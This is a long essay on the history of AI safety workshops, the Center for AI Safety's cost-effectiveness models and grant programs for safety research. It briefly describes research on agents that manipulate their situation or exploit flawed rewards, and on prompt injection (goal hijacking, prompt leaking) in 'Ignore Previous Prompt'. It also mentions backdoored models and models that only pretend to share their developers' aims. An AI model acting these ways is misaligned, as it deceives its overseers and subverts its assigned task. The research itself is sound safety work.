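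### Two ideas of safety in 2019

SafeML's organizers wanted to bring together people who studied the failures of present systems and people who worried about future ones. According to ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, they also wanted to make the conference's researchers more aware that a positive impact "does not come for free". They divided safety into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Four of the eight organizers came from DeepMind, including Victoria Krakovna, who had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk.

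About 100 people attended. Krakovna counted 35 accepted papers, only five of them on long-term safety. Fourteen were on adversarial examples, because half of the near-term safety submissions had been about them. The rest covered interpretability, safe reinforcement learning, fairness, verification, privacy and other kinds of robustness.

The five long-term papers illustrate the alignment research of the time. Krueger and three colleagues studied agents that change their situation to make a task easier instead of solving the task as given. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early every day, which makes the answer easy to guess. They showed this behavior in experiments and described a way to avoid it. Ryan Carey tested "quantilization" as a defense against systems that exploit a flawed reward. A quantilizing agent starts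 with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the better ones rather than taking the action with the highest predicted reward. In Carey's modified versions of three standard environments, it earned more true reward than a normal reinforcement learning agent or one that only imitated its examples.

The other three were more varied. Vanessa Kosoy proved results about an algorithm that hands risky decisions to an adviser. Zac Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few small worlds and tested whether they avoided catastrophes in new ones. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market of private regulators that governments would oversee.

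Panelists at SafeML linked adversarial examples to reward gaming, as Hendrycks would two years later. But they also warned that similar problems may need different solutions, since a defense that works for today's image classifiers may not be general enough to help with alignment. This is a serious difficulty for a workshop that mixes robustness and alignment researchers, who can agree on what their problems have in common and still have little use for each other's methods.

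The NeurIPS workshop that December, *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making* (2019), came from a different tradition, and much of its material came from control engineering and operations research. It described safety as safe interaction with users and good performance despite noise, uncertainty and errors in a system's model of the world. Its speakers talked about self-driving cars, robots, fair rankings in search engines, and how to judge a new decision rule from old data when trying it out would be dangerous. Javier García and Fernando Fernández had already published a long survey of safe reinforcement learning in 2015, a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

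Researchers outside the campaigns were organizing safety workshops at the main conferences from 2019. The two groups overlapped slightly. The NeurIPS workshop *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* lists Krakovna as a poster presenter.

ICML held two related workshops on the same day in June 2019. *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* was about people who manipulate or misuse models. *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning*, which Hendrycks helped to organize, was about how models handle unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits may confidently label a picture of a cat as a digit. Two years later, ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* covered both attacks on models and rules that a safe system must obey, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. At the same conference, *Responsible AI (RAI)* put safety first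 among the ideals to be examined, ahead of interpretability, robustness and fairness. These specialized workshops covered topics that the Center for AI Safety would later include in ML safety, and they took place well before the center's own general workshop.

### The 2022 ML Safety Workshop

The Center for AI Safety held its workshop on December 9, 2022, during the online week of NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists five organizers: Hendrycks, Krakovna, Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley. All five had taken part in the 2019 workshops. Krakovna had organized SafeML, and Steinhardt and Carlini had reviewed papers for it. SafeML's *Accepted Papers* includes one paper by Hendrycks and two colleagues and another that Carlini co-wrote. The ICML (2019) workshop book lists Song and Steinhardt as organizers of the security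 and privacy workshop.

The four topics were the same as those in the 2021 list of problems. Robustness was also one of SafeML's three areas, and monitoring and alignment corresponded roughly to the other two, assurance and specification. Systemic safety had no counterpart at SafeML. Fairness and privacy, which SafeML had named, were not in the description, but the organizers still accepted several papers on them.

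The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, an unusually large sum for a workshop. Half was for the best papers. The other half, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, was for papers that discussed how they would help reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI. To win one of these latter prizes, authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. They could do this in an appendix, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested with their X-Risk Sheet that summer. So an author could finish a paper for other reasons and then add a few pages to compete for this money.

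The organizers announced it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. This is probably true if "emphasize" and "explicitly" are read strictly. SafeML's description mentions "more advanced systems" and machines that resist being switched off, but not human extinction. Researchers who worried about extinction had organized earlier workshops, including the 2017 one on aligned AI and some at AAAI, a general AI conference outside the main three. One of the AAAI workshops was SafeAI 2019, whose program included a paper on safety-relevant characteristics of AI by researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *SafeAI 2019*, 2019).

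The explicit language was mostly in the announcement and the prize rules. The description on NeurIPS's site uses the phrase "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but not "existential risk". Hendrycks had made a similar choice with the 2021 paper and its accompanying forum posts. But the prize rules made the motive clear to any researcher who read them in 2022, so the organizers were more open than they had been a year earlier.

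The program also included talks for both audiences. Sharon Li spoke about shifts in the data a model receives, Bo Li about trustworthy machine learning, Dorsa Sadigh about robots and David Bau about editing what a model knows. Krueger discussed why people fail to specify what they want, and Sam Bowman of New York University gave a talk called "What's the deal with AI safety?" There were 133 posters and two 45-minute poster sessions.

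The workshop was online, but Krueger and Orpheus Lummis ran an ML Safety social at the in-person part of the conference. The listing *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) gives the social's location as one of the meeting rooms.

### The winners and the other papers

Ten papers won best-paper awards, according to AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*. Each would have received $5,000 if the organizers divided the money equally. AE Studio is a software company whose own researchers won in the adversarial robustness category with "Ignore Previous Prompt". They had written a program to show that simple text could make a language model abandon its task, which they called goal hijacking, or reveal its hidden instructions, which they called prompt leaking. Both are forms of prompt injection, which one of the Inverse Scaling Prize's winning tasks also tested.

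University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* reports that another award went to four Oxford computer scientists. They studied side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal. A simple remedy is to penalize the agent for how far it moves the world from a reference state, but a crude penalty can stop it from doing its task. The group designed measures of distance that prevented side effects while letting the agent finish the task.

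The $50,000 prize money for risk analyses was the workshop's most distinctive feature, but it is unclear who won it. It would be useful to know whether the winners were new to the subject or had been writing about existential risk for years.

The papers at the 2022 workshop covered much the same subjects as those at SafeML in 2019. Ten of SafeML's 35 titles (29%) are about adversarial examples, attacks or similar threats, and 42 of the 133 titles from 2022 (32%) mention adversaries, attacks, poisoned data or backdoors. Five of the SafeML papers (14%) were on long-term safety, while roughly 20 of the 2022 titles (15%) deal with reward functions, side effects, deception or other traditional alignment topics. The number of alignment papers thus grew in proportion to the workshop, which was nearly four times as large. Titles are a rough guide, and reading all 133 papers might produce different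 counts. But the similarity suggests that talking openly about existential risk, and paying authors to do so, did little to change which research people submitted.

Openness about existential risk doesn't seem to have driven ordinary researchers away either, though Hendrycks feared in 2021 that it would. Cihang Xie, Bo Li, Ding Zhao and Tom Goldstein, four of the seven organizers of the 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety, had papers at the 2022 workshop. They had other places to send their work, including another online NeurIPS workshop, held the same day, on the security, privacy, fairness and ethics of machine learning.

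### More workshops, and narrower ones

The Center for AI Safety did not make its workshop an annual event, but other people soon organized workshops on similar subjects. The center lists its workshop among its past projects, alongside three best-paper awards it funded in 2022 at ECCV, a computer vision conference. Those awards were for research on attacks that go beyond tiny changes to an image, including kinds that a model's designers had not foreseen.

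SoLaR was the closest to a successor. Its organizers included Krueger and Bowman, who had both spoken in 2022; Yawen Duan, who had co-written two of the 2022 papers; and Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft, known for research on bias in language technology. Under the heading of social responsibility, the workshop took papers on discrimination and misinformation as well as on alignment. SafeML had tried the same mixture, but SoLaR limited it to language models. SoLaR returned to NeurIPS in 2024 and moved in 2025 to COLM, a newer conference on language models. It has lasted longer than either SafeML or the ML Safety Workshop.

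In 2024 company researchers took over much of the organizing, and safety workshops no longer depended on people connected to the campaigns, though some connections remained. Most organizers of the Next Generation of AI Safety workshop at ICML worked at OpenAI, Google, Meta or Cohere, and none of them worked for a field-building nonprofit. By then these companies had products with millions of users and a commercial reason to care about jailbreaks and harmful answers. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, who had reviewed papers for SafeML, was one of the few organizers with a link to the earlier workshops. The organizers of Safe Generative AI at NeurIPS that December included Yoshua Bengio, whose institute in Montreal had received one of Open Philanthropy's early grants for safety research.

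Narrower workshops multiplied at about the same time, on subjects that in 2022 would have shared a single workshop with 133 posters. Researchers held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024 and another at NeurIPS 2025. One of the organizers, Fazl Barez, had presented a paper at the 2022 workshop. ICML had a workshop on technical AI governance in 2025, which covered tools that regulators might need. That December, NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) dealt with the danger that people could use drug-discovery tools to design new pathogens and toxins.

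The security and robustness workshops of 2019 were already specialized, and most of their topics were older than the term "ML safety". The newer workshops specialized in problems that large models had created or made much more urgent, and several dealt with risks that safety advocates had been describing for years.

Governments and nonprofits have also become active around the conferences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to present ten papers at NeurIPS 2025, host a full-day workshop with the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, and join the Center for AI Safety on a panel about agents. Just before the conference, more than 300 researchers attended a separate FAR.AI workshop (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, FAR.AI, 2025), about three times the attendance at SafeML. FAR.AI had held similar workshops alongside NeurIPS in 2023, ICML in 2024 and ICLR in 2025.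 In the first half of 2026 it ran another with the Center for AI Safety, on ways to verify AI systems from training to deployment.

A nonprofit that runs its own event can choose the guests and does not have to compete for a workshop slot at a conference. This is probably better for the discussion, because participants can skip the introductory arguments. But it is weaker evidence of academic acceptance, since running such an event mainly requires money. Fairness researchers also left the main conferences' workshops for their own event, but theirs became a peer-reviewed conference that counts toward an academic career, unlike an invitation to an alignment workshop.

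### Did workshop papers reach a main track?

At least five of SafeML's 30 near-term papers reached the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR within about a year, some under a new title. They include Hendrycks's paper, which showed that first training a model on a large general dataset makes it more robust, and a paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues on the limits of a popular method for verifying neural networks. None of the five long-term papers seems to have made it to a main track in that time, even though Krueger's co-authors included Leike and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

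This fits the worry that reviewers reject unfamiliar topics, but five papers are too few to show it. If each had the same one-in-six chance as the near-term papers, there would be about a 40% chance that all five missed. Some authors may never have submitted to a main track. A proposal for regulatory markets, for instance, suits a law or policy journal better.

More of the 2022 papers succeeded, with ICLR accepting at least ten for its main track in 2023. One traced how a small language model identifies whom a sentence refers to, and another measured a model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer rather than the exact wording. ICML 2023 accepted a paper by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, who had trained a program that played Go badly but beat one of the strongest Go programs by causing it to blunder. All three papers are clearly safety research, so main-track reviewers were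 accepting at least some safety research by 2023.

The workshop probably had little to do with the ICLR acceptances. ICLR's deadline for full papers was September 28, 2022, two days before the workshop's deadline. Researchers had already written these papers and submitted them to the main track, and the workshop gave the papers an early audience while ICLR's decision was pending.

These examples also make the success rate look higher than it was. Krueger co-wrote five of the 133 papers, a small sample that wasn't chosen for its results, and two of the five reached a main track. One was about predicting how a model's performance changes with its size, and the other was about how different trained networks relate to each other. Many machine learning researchers would find both topics interesting without any concern for safety. The three that seem to have remained workshop papers include the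 one closest to traditional alignment research, on how easily a reward function learned from data can break down.

"Ignore Previous Prompt" became one of the standard references on prompt injection, although it never appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

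## How did the Center for AI Safety estimate what its events were worth?

The Center for AI Safety commissioned cost-effectiveness models to compare programs such as workshops and doctoral scholarships, because attendance figures and paper counts don't show which is the better use of money. It published the models and their code in July 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the Trojan Detection Challenge, the 2022 NeurIPS workshop and the ML Safety social at the same conference. A companion analysis covers programs for students.

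By these estimates, all three events were better value than paying researchers directly. The social did best, producing about 170 times as much value per dollar as funding a talented scientist. The estimates depend on how much the events changed what people went on to study, which the modelers assumed rather than measured.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The scientist also has to do the work now and stay in AI. Other work counts for more or less than this, depending on seven factors that the modelers multiplied together and added up over a career of up to 60 years:

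QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × researcher type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A program's estimated benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it, so a researcher who would have worked on trojans anyway adds nothing to the estimate.

The modelers illustrated the formula with an invented program that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Without the program, all of them would spend 60 years on topics irrelevant to safety. The program gives each a 1% chance of spending those years on adversarial robustness instead. Every other factor is 1, so the program produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per participant. That makes 60 QARYs for $100,000, or 600 per $1 million.

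For the real programs, they replaced these round numbers with estimates from the Center's staff and from people who had run such programs. The table also includes two hypothetical events and two "baselines", in which a funder pays either a scientist for one year or a doctoral student for five years to work on trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
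| Hypothetical prize on aversion to power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
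| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

### Cheap events and heavily weighted professors

Cost per participant explains most of the gap between the events and the baselines. It was about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the trojan challenge, compared with $250,000 or $500,000 for one funded researcher. The social's figure was so low partly because the modelers counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes. For the workshop, they counted people who submitted papers and anyone who engaged with at least one complete presentation.

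The estimates also depend heavily on the weights for types of researcher. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, so one professor is worth 100 doctoral students. A student's expected weight rises to 0.67 after graduation because some graduates become scientists or professors. The weights roughly doubled the estimates for the social and the workshop, which attracted many professors. They cut the estimate for the trojan challenge by more than half because many of its entrants were engineers.

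Relevance is the most disputed of the weights. Adversarial robustness counts as 1 by definition, trojans as 10 and research on making systems averse to gaining power as 100. In their 2022 forum post, Woodside and Hendrycks had rated these three topics equally for importance and tractability, but had given them one, two and three dots respectively for neglectedness. Each extra dot corresponds to a factor of ten in the models, though that may be a coincidence. The hypothetical prize on aversion to power does so well almost entirely because of this weight, since it otherwise differs from the trojan challenge only in having $15,000 less in prize money.

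The other hypothetical event is the NeurIPS workshop with $75,000 less in prizes. It would produce only 110 fewer QARYs than the actual workshop's 360, so the last $75,000 bought about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. That rate is still far above the baselines, but it suggests that the $100,000 in prizes was the least efficient part of the event. The modelers advised "healthy skepticism" about results at other budgets, because they had set the link between money and attendance very informally.

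### How small was the assumed shift?

For the trojan challenge, the modelers assumed that half of the research by the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered was already on trojans, which they rated ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The other half was on topics a tenth as relevant as adversarial robustness, so average relevance was (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 5.05. To model the challenge's effect, they reassigned 2% of all this research to trojans. This raised the average only to 5.15, because half of the reassigned research was already on trojans. They assumed that engineers did not change their research.

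The social is the easiest result to check by hand, because its whole benefit comes from what people did afterwards. One reader who ran the code found that it used a figure of about 310 attendees, equivalent to 680 scientists. Their average relevance rose by about 0.0514, from about 0.206 to 0.257. Over 60 years, that is 680 × 0.0514 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs. But the modelers valued research 20% less for each year of delay, which makes 60 years of research worth about four and a half years today. That leaves about 157 QARYs, and some allowance for lower productivity and people leaving AI reduces the total to 150.

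If the assumed shift were half as large, the social would produce 75 QARYs, or 14,500 per $1 million. It would still match the funded scientist if the shift were 1/170 of the assumed size. That margin is large only because the event cost so little, and it isn't evidence that the event changed anyone's research. If the subject had put some visitors off, a similarly small shift in the other direction would have made the social harmful.

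The trojan challenge has much less room for error. If its shift were half as large, its estimated benefit would fall to roughly 200 per $1 million, close to the scientist's 170. Even with no lasting shift, it would have a little benefit because entrants worked on trojans during the competition.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that asking practitioners for their impressions "is not a robust method" for estimating such an important number. It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of similar non-participants. This would be the right kind of study, but effects this small would be very hard to detect. If a program raised the share of researchers working on trojans from 50% to 51%, a simple comparison would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably.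 Using each person's earlier record would reduce that number, but the trojan challenge had only about 200 participants in the model.

### Students and the value of early research

The student programs mostly scored lower, and the Center for AI Safety found no single cause. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program with scholarships for selected high school students, was hurt by its high cost per participant. Its organizers were too busy to discuss the assumptions, and the model excluded any benefits outside technical safety research. ML Safety Scholars scored poorly because the modelers thought it changed its students' later research relatively little. That is plausible, since most of them were already interested in the subject. The student group, a composite of real groups at top universities, benefited from including doctoral students, who would be doing research soon. The undergraduate stipends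 did well on every factor.

The comparison between students and professionals depends heavily on the 20% discount. Before the adjustments for time, productivity and leaving the field, the stipends scored 18,000 per $1 million, more than three times the trojan challenge's 5,500. After the adjustments, they scored 340, slightly less than the challenge's 390. An undergraduate may take eight years to finish a doctorate, and at this rate a year of research eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as a year of research today.

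The modelers justified the discount by arguing that new subfields often grow exponentially. If mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, they thought, the field might have had 20% more researchers in 2023. They also considered a rate of 30% plausible. But they acknowledged that other people expect the most useful safety work to need more advanced models, in which case later research could be worth more than early research. The modelers would want six research years in eight years' time in exchange for one today, while someone who valued each later year 20% more would accept less than a quarter of one. At very low discount rates, the undergraduate stipends came out best among the student and professional programs the modelers compared.

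The discount barely affects the ranking of the three professional events, because all of them are meant to change research immediately. The adjustments for time, productivity and people leaving the field cut each event's score to about a fourteenth.

### Were the baselines fair?

Several readers were puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years of research. The modelers explained that they assumed someone ten times as able as the average researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, and small adjustments for time and productivity reduce it to 84. The doctoral student gets the same factor of 100, but counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive midway through the degree as at the peak of a career. Five years of discounting reduce the total further.

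Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found that every ability setting was 1. The modelers do not seem to have answered publicly. If the baselines did use a factor of ten, the comparison favored them, because the modelers assumed average ability for everyone at the professional events. With average ability, the scientist would score about 17 per $1 million and the doctoral student 3.5.

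A different assumption lowered the baselines' scores more. The modelers assumed that the effects of a five-minute visit to a social would last for the rest of a career, but that a funded researcher would go back to irrelevant work as soon as the money ran out. People fund doctorates largely for what the student does later, so this is a strange way to value one. Using the model's own weights, a student who stayed with trojans after graduating would add at most about 100 QARYs, raising the score from 35 to as much as 430 per $1 million. The scientist's score could reach about 900 in the same way. Both figures leave out lower productivity and the chance of leaving AI, and many funded researchers would change topics. Even so, the trojan challenge's lead over direct funding could easily disappear. The workshop and the social would stay ahead if their assumed shifts were right.

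### Where did the numbers come from?

The reader who ran the code was surprised that a social could be worth about half a QARY per attendee, and wondered whether the modelers knew of a valuable collaboration that had begun there. They also noticed that the code divided a total by 400 attendees even though it assumed about 310 on average, so one of the figures was probably wrong. Nobody seems to have replied publicly. If this is an error, it is small compared with the uncertainty about the shift.

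A second critic asked how the modelers had estimated the number of "conversions", people who moved to more relevant research. The modelers replied that they had asked practitioners which topics participants worked on before and after each program, then multiplied the answers by the Center's relevance weights. They called this "far from a perfect process" and wanted to survey participants directly in future. They also argued that conversions had little effect on how the three events compared. The assumed effects differed by a factor of only about two, while costs per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and average researcher weights by a factor of about seven.

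The critic was not satisfied, arguing that the assumed effects were similar because the practitioners had guessed similar values. If workshops really produced 100 times as many conversions as socials, the ranking would change. The critic accepted that an organization might want to turn its intuitions into decisions this way, but thought outsiders could learn little from the exercise beyond what those intuitions were.

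The criticism seems right about the results. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, as the modelers intended. They described most of the inputs as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and warned that a program's estimated impact could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance. They also tested smaller changes, such as different wages or a different mix of participants. The estimates for the workshop and the trojan challenge were fairly robust to these changes, but the estimate for the social was not, because more than half of its $5,200 budget was fixed cost and a rise in labor costs could leave no money for participants.

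The social's high score was not a reason to spend a large budget on socials, because a conference has room for a limited number and the modelers expected workshops and prizes to scale better with more money. It is unclear whether the Center used the results in its planning. A reader of the student analysis asked whether it had changed its programs because of them, but apparently got no answer. The Center did not make the NeurIPS workshop an annual event, even though the workshop scored about 19 times the value of funding a scientist in the Center's own model.

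## What did grants to university labs pay for, and what had to be published?

The Center for AI Safety compared its events with the cost of paying a scientist or doctoral student directly. Other funders had been paying university labs for safety research since 2015. Their grants paid mostly for people's time, and later also for computing. Four major calls for proposals between 2015 and 2025 have public terms, and none makes funding conditional on a conference accepting a paper.

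### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

In January 2015 Elon Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. This was a lot of money for the subject at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for projects lasting up to three years. About half was meant for computer science, and the rest was for policy, law, economics and education. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than just more capable. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The institute wanted to pay for work that conventional funders would not, and warned that projects suited to its grants would generally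 be poor candidates for funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

About 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Open Philanthropy thought that $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. The institute funded 37 projects, or about one for every eight applicants. Its annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, about 7% of the money requested, though a later page says $6.5 million.

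Most of the grants were small. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for two institutes that studied existential risk, but many of the other projects received about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that is less than the cost of one graduate student. Researchers could spend the money on salaries, time off from teaching, travel, workshops, modest equipment and journal publication fees.

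The conditions on Musk's donation and advice from reviewers both kept budgets down. The institute had to pay out $2 million of the donation in each of three years, so it could not spend the full amount if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's staff helped rework about ten budgets to fit. The institute also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that several applicants considered withdrawing because the proposals were long and the sums modest. GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, suspected that this was partly why few projects were about deep learning, which was then taking over the main conferences.

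### One grant from call to paper

Thomas Dietterich, a computer science professor at Oregon State University, won one of the grants for a project on detecting and explaining anomalies. Applicants had until March 1, 2015 to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV listing all their publications. The institute hoped to attract people from other areas, so it said that "prior relevant publications are not required".

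Applicants who reached the second round had until May 17 to write a proposal of up to 15 pages, which had to explain how they might communicate their results to other scientists. The institute also advised them to name the publications, software or events they expected to produce each year, and preferred projects that would make these freely available. It announced the winners on July 1. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the money arrived in September and the longest grants ended in August 2018. Recipients had to report their progress once a year.

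In July 2018 Dietterich, Hendrycks and three colleagues presented "Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees" in the main track of ICML. Their method raises an alarm when an object looks too unfamiliar to belong to any category a classifier has learned. It sets the threshold so that, with high probability, the system catches a chosen share of the truly new objects, say 95%. This requires an upper limit on how common such objects are. The subject and date fit the grant, but university labs usually have several sources of money, so the grant may have paid for only part of the work.

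The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted more than 40 academic publications by all the recipients in the first year and a half, and Open Philanthropy counted 43 peer-reviewed papers. If the recipients had spent half of the money by then, they would have spent about $80,000 per paper. The grants also supported workshops, including the one Steinhardt helped run at ICML in 2016.

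A count of papers does not show how many would have been written without the grants. After watching the projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy was more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue what the researchers would have done anyway. It thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants went to people or organizations in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work without the money.

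### Larger grants and a federal program

Open Philanthropy later made much larger grants to university groups that it chose itself. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start a center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. A year later it gave $2.4 million to the Montreal institute where Bengio worked. More recently, Open Philanthropy recommended about £4.25 million over four years for a program on technical AI governance at Oxford. It also gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says it has considered only people nominated by experts, because it lacks the staff to evaluate more applicants. One of these grants went to a Berkeley researcher who studies how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than people do.

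In 2023 the NSF, the main US government funder of academic computer science, started a program dedicated to safety research, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It planned to award $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and $1.5 million for larger ones. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

The NSF would not fund projects that made systems safer mainly by improving their accuracy at ordinary tasks. Hendrycks and Woodside had proposed much the same rule the year before. The NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, even though adversarial robustness was one of the twelve problems on Hendrycks's list. Applicants had to define precisely what "safe" meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to test it. For the larger grants, they also had to run experiments on a real system.

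The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. At least one award from the partnership is due to run until July 2027. The award's abstract, as copied on GrantEngine, a site for grant applicants, describes tests of self-driving methods on small autonomous cars.

### The calls of 2025

In its *Request for Proposals*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months. It listed 21 research areas, most of them about large language models, and starred its favorites. The starred areas included hidden backdoors and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Applicants began by submitting 300 words and could ask for anything from credits for using a company's model to money for a new organization. New professors could request start-up money for their labs. Open Philanthropy encouraged people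 to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. Huan Sun, an associate professor at Ohio State, won two of the grants, according to a university notice on Granted AI.

Open Philanthropy limited indirect costs, which universities charge for buildings and administration, to 10% of a project's direct costs. The Future of Life Institute's limit had been 15%. American universities often charge the federal government more than 50%, so a project with $100,000 in direct costs might bring a university another $50,000 from the NSF but $10,000 from Open Philanthropy. A low limit leaves more of a donor's money for research, but it gives university administrators less reason to want the grant.

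Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for the SafeBench prizes, made 27 grants totaling $10 million in 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 forum digest, carried a forecast that Schmidt Sciences would give about $20 million that year. Most of the organization's wider AI program is about using AI for good or making it more capable.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with money from governments, foundations and AI companies. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, along with computing and advice from its own researchers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the British government's *OpenAI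 and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Several of the British grants went to academics not known for safety research. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what those systems should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Hendrycks had wanted to attract researchers like these with interesting problems, and the British grants also provided money and computing.

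Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since expanded its funding far beyond its 2025 call. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. But the largest grants it describes did not go to university labs. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, which is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Academics may still benefit indirectly from $10 million that will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

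### Free computing

A lab can afford salaries and still lack the specialized chips it needs to study large models. The Center for AI Safety therefore lets safety researchers train large AI systems and run existing ones on its computing cluster for free. This costs the center less than giving each lab its own machines, because many groups can share the same chips, and the university receives no cash from which it could deduct overhead.

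The center's overview of its projects gives no count of the researchers who have used the cluster or the papers they have produced. Even with those counts, the cluster's contribution would be hard to measure, because a lab may use it for a project that another funder is paying for. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the Alignment Project also offered money or credits for computing, so the center is no longer unusual in providing it.

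### Publication conditions

Funders can consider an applicant's past papers, ask what papers a project will produce, count those papers in reports, or require authors to acknowledge the grant. The table compares the public terms of the four calls.

| Call | Money | Role of past papers | What recipients had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million for 37 projects | Applicants listed them but needed none on safety | Report progress once a year |
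| NSF, 2023 and 2024 | $20 million planned; $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round | Reviewers considered the team's qualifications | List publications in reports and acknowledge the funders |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million planned | Newcomers could apply | No duty to publish in the call |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million for 60 projects | The team's track record counted | Report on milestones before payment and submit a final report |

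The NSF had the most detailed terms. It required "appropriate acknowledgment of NSF and partner support in reports and/or publications", and its sample wording was "supported in part by funds provided to the National Science Foundation by Open Philanthropy". Recipients must also list their publications and other results in reports to the NSF, which shares the information with the donors. If they miss a report, the NSF delays further money for every lead researcher named on the grant. Recipients whose project failed and produced no papers can still meet these terms by reporting that on time.

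The Alignment Project asked applicants how they would share their findings, which could be through a paper, a policy recommendation or a tool. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set out monthly payments for completed work, subject to reports on agreed milestones. Grantees could choose a finished paper as a milestone, but the institute did not ask for one.

Publication records have also become more important in some later calls for proposals. The Future of Life Institute listed the researcher's track record among the criteria for its 2024 grants on reducing the risks of AGI, according to the funding site fundsforNGOs. This criterion makes it easier to pick people who will finish their projects, but it favors established academics over the newcomers the institute had tried to attract in 2015.

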